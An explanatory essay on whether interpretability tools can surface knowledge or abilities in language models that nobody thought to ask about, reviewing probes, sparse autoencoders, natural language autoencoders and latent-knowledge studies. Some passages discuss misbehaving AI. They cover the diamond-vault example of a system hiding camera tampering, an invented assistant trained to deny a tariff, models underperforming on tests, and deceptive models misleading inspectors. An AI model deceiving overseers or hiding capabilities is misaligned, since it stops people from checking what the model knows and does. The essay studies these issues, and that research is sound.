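# Can interpretability reveal what a model knows or can do when nobody has thought to ask?

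## What does it mean for a model to hold something nobody has asked about?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal numbers represent and how they produce its behaviour. Researchers often start with a specific question, such as whether a model represents a statement as false. A more ambitious use of the same methods would be to find associations, knowledge or abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

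The people who write most software know roughly what it does, so it would be strange to search it for something nobody has asked about. Language models are different because of how developers make them.

### How training produces abilities that nobody specified

Developers choose the network's design, collect a very large body of text and set an objective, which in the first stage of training is typically to predict the next word. The network predicts the next word for each stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting internal patterns as discovered automatically by the model rather than coded by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers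 therefore need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

A network trained to predict words can learn other skills because they improve its predictions. Some of the training text contains sums, for example, and a network that can add will predict what follows "212 + 345 =" better than one that cannot. The same goes for translation and computer code. Nobody lists in advance the skills a network should learn. Training gives developers a single figure, the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are on average, but no list of the skills the network has learned.

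The loss is a poor guide to particular skills. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed that the loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add data, computing power and weights, while individual abilities can appear abruptly. The paper's clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might output, so performance on it can change fast while the average loss hardly moves. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president for research when GPT-3 came out, later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the average is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but compared specific abilities to the weather on a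 particular day.

People had at least thought to test addition. Ganguli and colleagues also made the stronger claim that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to give the model an input that requires them.

Early examples came from GPT-3. *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (New York Times, 2020) described how Jordan Singer, a product designer, gave the model several plain-English descriptions of phone apps, along with matching code for Figma, a design tool. GPT-3 could then write such code for new descriptions, though the code was sometimes flawed. According to the article, this surprised even GPT-3's designers, who had built it only to predict the next word. *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, Washington Post, 2023) reported a similar story that Amodei told on stage in 2023, after he had co-founded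 Anthropic, a rival to OpenAI. He said OpenAI had found unanticipated abilities during training, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python, but learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. He said developers have to "deploy it to a million people" before they discover some of what a model can do, and he worried that somebody could make a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

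This is one executive's recollection from more than two years later, though the 2020 newspaper article also reports the surprise. It is decent evidence that models have abilities their makers don't know about. But users found these abilities by typing things into GPT-3, so the account doesn't show that looking inside the model would have found them.

Sometimes people discover a better way to ask a model for something it can already do. Matuschak, in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. People discovered it well after OpenAI had developed GPT-3. Getting a model to show knowledge or an ability it has, by prompting, training or other means, is called elicitation.

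### Reading a model from outside and from inside

A network converts text to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Weights stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with every input, so they may not reveal knowledge that nobody has asked about. A model may have learned a lot about Byzantine coins, all of it stored somewhere in the weights, but the activations it computes while reading a cake recipe may contain no trace of it.

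A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers once hoped to find one concept per neuron, meaning one per number in the list, but as Sharkey and colleagues recount, single neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. A direction combines all the numbers instead. It is a second list, *w*, with a fixed factor for each entry of an activation *h*. Multiplying each entry by its factor and adding the products gives a total, *w·h*, that is high when the concept is present and low when it is not.

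The simplest tool built on this idea is the probe, a classifier trained to read one chosen property from activations. To build a probe for French, a researcher feeds the model a few thousand sentences, labels each one French or not French, and fits *w* so that *w·h* separates the two groups. The probe can then label new sentences. Because a probe detects a correlation, its success shows that the activations carry the information, but not whether the network uses it. Somebody also has to choose the property beforehand, so probes are poorly suited to finding properties nobody has thought of. Researchers can use other tools, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, to examine an activation without choosing a property in advance.

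All of these are white-box methods, which read or change a model's internal states. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can see weights and activations can interpret a model more thoroughly and mount stronger attacks on it than auditors who can only query it. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, because they are samples of that behaviour. A claim about what an internal pattern represents is an interpretation and can be wrong. Elicitation includes methods of both kinds. Prompting uses only inputs and outputs, while further training changes the weights, though some companies sell it as a service without letting the customer see them.

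### Four cases

Content can go unstated for quite different reasons. The following examples are invented.

A museum uses a language model only to correct the punctuation in its catalogue. If the curators gave the model a description of an unsigned clock's mechanism and asked which workshop made it, the model would answer correctly, but nobody has asked.

An insurer's model reads letters from customers. Its activations differ reliably between letters that customers wrote themselves and letters that a relative wrote for them, because the distinction helps it predict the next word. Yet when a clerk asks the model who wrote a letter, its answers are no more accurate than chance.

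A phone company trains its assistant to deny that a cheap tariff exists. The assistant applies the tariff's price correctly when it checks old bills, but it tells every customer who asks that the tariff doesn't exist.

A network uses sound recordings of beehives to predict which colonies will die over the winter, and it does so better than any beekeeper. It relies on something in the hum that no beekeeper or biologist has a word for, so it represents something no human knows.

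Sharkey and colleagues make the general argument behind the beehive example. If an AI system outperforms human-designed tools in some scientific field, this suggests that it represents something about the world that we don't yet know. It doesn't show that this unknown thing is of interest. They also mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The beehive network might likewise be picking up the hiss of one apiary's microphone, which the beekeepers would neither know nor care about.

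Strictly speaking, only the clock and the beehives involve something nobody has asked about. The letters and the tariff matter because somebody already knows the right answer, so researchers can check whether a tool recovers it. Much of the controlled evidence comes from set-ups of this kind, but a tool that succeeds in them may still fail on questions nobody has framed.

These cases can also be hard to separate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) counts anything a model "can't or won't state when asked" as latent knowledge. That is sensible for many purposes, because a model that can't answer may give the same wrong response as one that won't. One failed question also doesn't settle much, since a model that fails on the first wording may succeed on the twentieth, in which case it only needed a better question.

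### Knowledge, capability and disposition

"Something the model holds" can mean knowledge, a capability or a disposition. Knowledge is a fact or an association, such as the fact that two common cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed. A capability is a task the model can do, such as picking out every dangerous pair in a storeroom inventory. A disposition is what the model tends to do, for example whether it warns a user who mentions both products in passing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes capabilities from dispositions, which it calls "propensities", and finds current tests unreliable for both.

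Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A model can have the fact about the two products and still lose track halfway down the inventory. A single success proves a capability, at least under the conditions of that test, but does not show how often the model will do the same thing unprompted. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on a version of GPT-3, found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. This established what the system could do, but very little about what an ordinary player would see. A model that doesn't show a behaviour may still be capable of it, since experimenters have observed models underperforming on tests. Even inferring knowledge from capability can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. A person might do this with simple carries, but the network had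 learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Bazzani and Mossing's experiments suggest that the difference also matters for inspection tools, because a tool that reads a model's knowledge well may not read its tendencies well. In one test of a tendency, they showed Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, and then one more with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the marker and asked again, to see whether the hint had caused the error. A judge then had to work out whether it had, using a tool's written description of the model's activations. Improvements to the tool that raised its scores on several other tests, including one about when a book was written, did not help here. Bazzani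 and Mossing think that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Anyone who reports that an inspection tool revealed hidden content in a model is claiming that the content is present in the model, that the tool surfaces it, and that the tool does so better than asking or testing the model would have.

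Another of Bazzani and Mossing's experiments shows how one of these claims can be true without another. They picked three attributes of a text that would help a model predict the next word but that chatbot training probably does not teach it to report: the age group of a blogger, the era of a book from between 1700 and 1920, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 wordings, giving it either the text itself or only verbal descriptions of four to eight activations taken from random places in the text. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions.

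This is good but incomplete evidence that the information is present in Qwen3-8B. The information reached the descriptions through the activations, but the tool that writes the descriptions is itself a trained language model. It could have done some of the inference, working out the era from traces of the prose preserved in the activations. In that case, Qwen3-8B would hold those traces without having inferred the era from them.

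A tool can fail to report information that is present in the model. After the early phase of the tool's training, its score on the book's era fell, even though its descriptions were improving by the measure it was trained on. The audited model had not changed, so the information was presumably still there, but the descriptions had stopped mentioning it. For the blogger's age, nothing the researchers tried after early training made much difference, and they suspect that the activations contain little information about it. A blank result could therefore mean either that the tool left the information out or that the model holds little of it.

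How inspection compares with asking depends on who asks and how. The descriptions did better than the text under almost all of the 32 wordings, which is a fairer test than a single question, though a determined tester could also have trained the model to answer. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, did far better than Qwen3-8B. Someone who only wanted to know when the book was written therefore didn't need an inspection tool, though this result doesn't show what Qwen3-8B represents, because Opus read the text and didn't inspect the smaller model. For GPT-3's websites, the alternative to a white-box tool was a large number of curious users, and the tool would have had to find the ability before one of them tweeted about it.

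## Why might looking inside find what questioning misses, and why might it not?

A body of writing can imply something that none of its authors noticed. Don Swanson, an information scientist, called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. His example was a treatment for Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers spasm. Swanson compared two groups of medical articles: 25 on how dietary fish oil changes the blood, and 34 on how similar changes might ease Raynaud's. No citation linked the two groups. Together they suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, an idea that Swanson said nobody had proposed before.

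A trial soon followed, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo, without telling them which they were taking. Swanson quoted the researchers' conclusion that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and may delay the spasms. The trial was small and the conclusion cautious, but the idea had been worth testing, and Swanson had got it entirely from other people's published work.

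A language model trained on medical journals would learn from both groups of articles. It might store the two halves of the argument separately, or training might join them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can join scattered facts. They trained GPT-3.5 further on short statements about five cities with code names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or compass direction from one of them to a known city at least 2,000 km away, with some error added to the distances. City 50337 was Paris, but no statement identified it. When the researchers asked ten models trained this way to name the cities, the answers were right 56% of the time on average. The models could also often pick out the local dish from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

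The researchers also put up to 200 of the statements directly into GPT-3.5's prompt, without the extra training and without letting it write out its reasoning, and it essentially failed. This suggests that the trained models had worked out the locations during training rather than when they were questioned. In a harder task, the training examples came from two unnamed mathematical functions, such as *x* − 1 and 3*x*. The models could then pick the right pair from a list more often than a baseline, though still poorly.

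GPT-3.5 is an old model now, and Treutlein and colleagues designed their data to make the hidden facts learnable. They called the ability unreliable and doubted that models of the time would show it in more complex situations that matter for safety. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can hold a fact that no document in its training data states. But the researchers got this fact out by asking, and they knew what to ask because they had hidden Paris in the data themselves. Someone searching a model for a new hypothesis like the fish-oil one has no label like "City 50337" to ask about.

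### The case for looking inside

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, suggested using neural networks as microscopes. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he presented as his own interpretation of Olah's views. People would train a network to predict some body of data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use what they found to decide what to do. A microscope version of Google Translate would give users access to the knowledge of language that the system uses to produce translations.

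The idea rests on Olah's claim that understanding a model means understanding the data behind it. If someone had trained a network on Swanson's journals, an inspector might have noticed a link between fish oil and Raynaud's without having either in mind. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) adds that inspectors should also check that the network only predicts and isn't optimising, meaning searching for ways to achieve some goal. According to Hubinger, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act for themselves, and he put more weight on using interpretability to audit models.

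Olah's *Interpretability*, a brief for a 2021 call for research proposals, argues that audits need interpretability because developers can test for, and train away, only the safety problems they anticipate. In ordinary software, programmers catch many unexpected faults by reading the code, but a network has no readable code unless somebody reconstructs it. Olah therefore asked for methods that can discover "unknown and unanticipated algorithms" without assuming in advance what a network computes. Sharkey and colleagues call this approach reverse engineering. Researchers divide a network into parts and work out what each part does, without first choosing a concept as they would for a probe.

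Olah's example was CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. Researchers who examined its neurons found some related to race and gender, which people who study bias commonly check, and others related to pregnancy, parental status and mental health. One neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Anyone could have tested CLIP for these associations, but few would have thought to test for all of them. The example supports the modest claim that inspection can add to the list of things to test, but it involves no concept that was new to people.

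Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that a tool can be good at suggesting concepts nobody has named even if it is bad at finding a named one. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Peng and colleagues discuss two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods or added nothing to them. In one, probes that used SAE features did no better across 113 classification tasks than probes that used the original activations. In the other, telling a model to mention a concept worked better than using an SAE to make it do so. In all these tasks, the researchers chose the concept beforehand.

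The results look better when concepts are the output of the search. In one study, researchers who wanted to know what makes people engage with news headlines used an SAE to break numerical representations of the headlines into features. They picked the features that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe each one. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful. Peng and colleagues think the results are better partly because researchers can check a suggestion afterwards. A feature for "headlines about protests" that misses half of them is a poor detector, but it may still lead somebody to check whether protests attract readers.

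This is a sensible explanation of why the same tool has produced such different results, but the evidence for its positive half is weaker. The same five researchers wrote the headline study and the paper that cites it as support. They also chose engagement as the thing to explain, and they found patterns in headlines. They did not test whether an SAE can find a fact that a language model holds and nobody was looking for.

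A thought experiment gives a more general reason to expect a model to contain hidden information. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief will tamper with it, the tampering must figure somewhere in the predictor's computation. A person who sees only the predicted footage would not know about the tampering.

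Christiano and colleagues want to train the model to answer a broad question, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. One such question can cover many methods of theft, so people could reject a dangerous plan without foreseeing how the theft would work. This narrows the gap between what people ask and what they fail to ask. But the answer has to come from what the predictor has worked out, which is hard to ensure.

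### Objections and replies

**Training may determine what a tool can report.** In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so developers would train the reporter on those situations and hope that it also answers honestly in others.

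Two very different reporters could pass this training. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state and *v* the actions and footage that a person can see. A direct translator uses *z* to report what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A human simulator uses only *v* to give the answer a person would give after seeing it. If the people labeling the training examples make no mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers on those examples, so the examples give no reason to expect one over the other. If the people do make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes. After a theft that people can't detect from *v*, the translator would report that the diamond is gone, and the simulator would report that it is safe.

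Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated reporters, since a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor's model of the world is large and strange enough, a translator could be even more complicated than a simulator. None of the penalties they considered worked in every case they could imagine.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sought a method that works in the worst case, so a single conceivable failure was enough to reject one. In practice, a reporter (a component trained to answer questions about what a model knows) might turn out honest, and researchers can test that on questions whose answers they know. Developers can also avoid using human answers in training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns only to rebuild a model's activations from a few features, so it has no human judgements to imitate. But a person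 or, more usually, another language model then has to describe each feature in words, and the description can be wrong or leave out the part that matters.

**People may recognise only the concepts they already have.** *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes this objection to much of the field. Probes need examples that people have labelled. Other methods don't, but researchers still tend to judge them by whether people can name what they find. So researchers would keep finding human concepts in models even if the models also represented much else. In Hubinger's account, Olah expected networks' concepts to become clearer as networks improved, up to about human level, and then to become "quite alien". People may also see familiar concepts that aren't there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of topic models, which sort words into clusters. People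 name the clusters, and a name can make an arbitrary cluster seem meaningful.

This objection is weaker when the finding involves familiar concepts. Fish oil and Raynaud's disease were both familiar, and only the link between them was new, so any doctor would have understood the finding. The objection is stronger for the imaginary beehive network, which relies on a sound that no beekeeper has a word for. People could invent a word, but only after noticing that they needed one.

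Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, suggest that researchers might notice a missing concept because it can make the known ones seem to contradict each other. As a rough illustration, suppose a shopkeeper finds that umbrellas and sunglasses sell on different days in every branch except one, where they sell together. Nothing about the products explains this, but the concept of a tourist would. Parisini and colleagues report that they can detect contradictions of this general kind in the representations of language and vision models. Researchers could use such a contradiction to learn that a concept is missing and which known concepts it affects, but they would still have to work out what the missing concept is.

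**The most valuable abilities may resist explanation.** Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction that a language model's valuable abilities lie exactly in the part that human-readable rules can't capture. If such rules could fully describe the model's behaviour on every input, they would amount to an expert system, a type of program that applies if-then rules collected from human experts. But expert systems are far weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist.

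Cheng illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Chinese text. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng thinks such skills are hard to put into words because every variable depends on all the others, so even an endless list of separate rules would fail. A common view is instead that these skills involve too many details.

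The argument by contradiction has a serious gap. The expert systems of the 1980s contained the rules that engineers could get by interviewing experts, so their weakness is poor evidence about the rules that someone might extract from a trained network. In Hubinger's account, Olah expected that people could turn a network into readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The lack of a complete explanation also doesn't show that the valuable part is the unexplained part. For example, researchers could describe the small network's Fourier method for modular addition once they had found it.

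Cheng accepts that partial explanations are still useful for science and safety, and a search for what nobody has asked about needs only partial ones. A finding like "Fish oil might help people with Raynaud's" fits in one sentence. The objection is more plausible for skills like the butcher's, because inspection might reveal that a model has such a skill without anyone being able to write down how it works.

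**Asking more questions may take less work than looking inside.** A language model can write thousands of questions when a person runs out, and in automated capability discovery one model invents tasks to try on another. Treutlein and colleagues got the name Paris out of GPT-3.5 by questioning it, without a white-box tool. Inspection also involves a large search. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. AI systems can label the features, but somebody still has to decide which labels deserve attention.

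Activations also depend on the input, so an inspector who doesn't know what to ask may not know what text to give the model either. This considerably weakens the case for inspection, because it brings back part of the problem inspection was supposed to avoid.

Looking inside a model depends less on thinking of the right question beforehand. A question usually tests one thing, while an inspector can look for anything that stands out in the activations for a single text. An inspector studying an insurer's model for another purpose could notice that its activations differ for letters written by a relative, whereas a tester would have to think to ask about it. More questions of the same sort wouldn't have helped, because the model couldn't answer them.

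More questions may not help much with a dishonest model. Amodei says that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. He hopes interpretability will eventually provide a kind of brain scan that finds a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. This was still an aspiration when he wrote it, and his company also hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. Only comparing questioning and inspection on the same models can settle which finds more for the same effort.

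### Letting the model teach

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a middle way in which a cooperative model helps people understand it. Over a long conversation, the model tracks what the user knows and finds confusing, and chooses what to explain next. The user doesn't need to know the right question, because the model can raise subjects unprompted. Kim and colleagues hope this could teach people concepts that no human has yet had. They mention earlier work that taught grandmasters chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program. A conversational version might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then design puzzles that introduce a new idea step by step.

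These examples are hypothetical, and the proposal would be hard to test because the user's replies are part of the method. Two people could have quite different conversations with the same model and learn different things. The method also suits some kinds of hidden content better than others. The museum's model might mention which workshop made the clock, but the insurer's model couldn't name the author of a letter, and the phone company's assistant would presumably leave the cheap tariff out of the lesson.

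Kim and colleagues write that their approach may miss important behaviour in deceptive models, and that methods which inspect a model directly may be better when the stakes are high. They also saw an opportunity in 2025, because most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception then.

They also reply by proposing "open-model surgery", which combines conversation with inspection. Researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of a network while the model explained what was changing, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see. This might well catch a model in a lie about a part the researchers had chosen to examine. It is less clear how it would help with a subject the model never brought up, since the researchers would have no particular reason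 to examine the parts of the network involved.

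## Do models hold knowledge that they do not state when asked?

Researchers can most easily compare questioning a model with inspecting its activations when they already know the right answers. They count how many questions the model answers correctly, then check whether its activations indicate the right answer more often. The activations usually do, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how well the researchers asked the questions.

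### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find what a model represents as true without relying on human judgments. A model that imitates human writing may repeat human mistakes, and a model rewarded for convincing people may learn errors that they can't detect. An ordinary probe can also learn human mistakes, because people have to label its training examples as true or false.

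Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on logic instead of labels. Researchers write a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations for each version. Exactly one version is true. A probe turns the two activations into probabilities: *p*⁺ that the "Yes" version is true, and *p*⁻ that the "No" version is. Training adjusts the probe to make this sum as small as possible, averaged over many questions:

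(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. With that term alone, the probe could give 0.5 for everything, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. Before training, the researchers also subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, to keep the probe from just detecting the last word.

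Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe trained without labels was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time, so the label-free probe missed much of what a probe could find.

Another test put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after). This shows that a model's answers can get worse while the information in its activations doesn't. The evidence comes from a single model, though, because most of the others weren't misled by the wrong answers.

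Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimise the formula without measuring truth. Suppose a probe gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every question longer than ten words, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms are then zero, the lowest possible value, although the probe only measures length. A probe that measures any other yes-or-no property of the questions can also score zero.

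The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and looked for a probe that separated positive from negative reviews. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probe's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance, and in many training runs it separated Banana from Shed perfectly.

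In a more realistic version, each prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's attitude only in general terms, and almost half the probes still predicted her view on the texts it applied to. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the method's assumption that fails here, which is that truth is the most prominent difference left once the researchers have removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated searches to have similar trouble, because a model may represent what some person or character believes as well as what is true. The human simulator in the diamond-vault example poses the same difficulty.

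The objection is convincing against a search for truth, but weaker against a search for anything unexpected, because the difference between Banana and Shed was a real pattern in the text. The mistake would have been to call that pattern truth. A search without labels can find a real pattern, but somebody still has to work out what it is.

### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, went back to questions with known answers and defined hidden knowledge more carefully. They take a factual question with a list of plausible answers, some right and some wrong, and use the model to give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that way of scoring, is

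*K* = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all right–wrong pairs)

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to words, such as the probability that it writes a particular answer or that it replies "True" when shown that answer. An internal score can also use activations. They define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

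One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The list had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the right one ahead in three pairs, and ranking them by its probability of "True" did so in five. A probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. It gave even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, but this doesn't affect *K*, which depends only on the order of the answers.

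The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe, which was trained on separate questions, beat the best of three external scores for every model and every type of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama.

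For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. This is the study's best evidence that repeating a question can fail to bring out something a model represents. The researchers used only one wording of each question to limit computation, so other wordings might have drawn out the right answer.

The probe could pick out "Volvo Buses" only because somebody had put it on the list. When the researchers used the probe to choose among answers the models had produced themselves, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have risen to 32.0% if they had added the missing correct answers. An investigator who doesn't know the answer can't add it, so the smaller improvement is the relevant one for discovery.

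### How much better questions can recover

A model may also seem ignorant because of the last step, which turns its internal scores into an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and a single change in meaning had made the other half invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right exactly 50% of the time. But a probe would score a random valid conclusion higher than a random invalid one about 96% of the time.

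But the model's output scores carried most of this information too. The model computes a score for "YES" and a score for "NO" to choose between them. The "YES" score minus the "NO" score, which Villuri and colleagues call the margin, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time. But the margin was positive for every conclusion, so the model always answered "YES". When the researchers used other problems to choose a higher cut-off, accuracy rose to 81% without any probe. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the margins back to around zero. When the model reasoned at length before answering, it got 90.2% right, about the same as the probe.

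Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. They make a good case for their own task, but a badly placed cut-off can't explain the Volvo result, because *K* depends only on how the scores rank the answers to a single question, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that ranking unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues also compared their probe with output probabilities, and the probe still did better.

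Villuri and colleagues also warn that a probe may succeed by picking up clues in the text itself. When they had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted which conclusions were right at least as well as probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be spotted without activations. Even in the YES-or-NO task, a probe on activations from the conclusion without the premises ranked 82% of pairs correctly, partly because a negated sentence often sounds implausible. Short names like "Volvo" probably contain fewer such clues, but any probe's success means little until someone has checked for them.

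*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Inside-Out*, suggests a different explanation for unstated facts. A model may need the right context to recall them. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article up to that point. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, one question might be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and its reverse "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

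GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. When models designed to reason did so, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. When the models could choose from a list, they were no worse at the reverse questions than at the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues therefore think that the right prompt may elicit some knowledge that seems available only from activations.

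That is plausible, but their study used only inputs and outputs, so it can't show that more context would have brought out the facts that the probe in *Inside-Out* detected. The most effective context was also the article that contained the fact, up to the sentence that stated it. Someone looking for a fact that nobody has thought of would have no such article.

### Things a chatbot has little practice in reporting

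Bazzani and Mossing tested whether Qwen3-8B could infer a blogger's age, a book's era and an essay writer's native language. They chose these because people ask chatbots to guess such things relatively rarely. The model did better when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text. The test used 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays by speakers of nine languages. Bazzani and Mossing removed any document that stated or directly implied the answer.

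The tool was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbaliser trained together with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the description alone. It wrote eight descriptions at each of four to eight places in a document, so Qwen3-8B had between 32 and 64 descriptions, which is much more help than a bare question about the text.

The verbaliser was itself a copy of Qwen3-8B with further training. Its first training examples came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, which read texts and listed the features most useful for predicting the next word. This training may have taught the verbaliser to mention things that Qwen3-8B already represented but didn't report, or made it better at inferring them itself.

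Even with the descriptions, Qwen3-8B didn't match what Claude Opus 4.8 could infer from the text alone. Longer training didn't reliably make the tool more useful. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests rose over the first 100 of 500 rounds in the main stage of training. After that, scores fell for identifying a book's era and for naming the method behind the model's answer to a maths problem.

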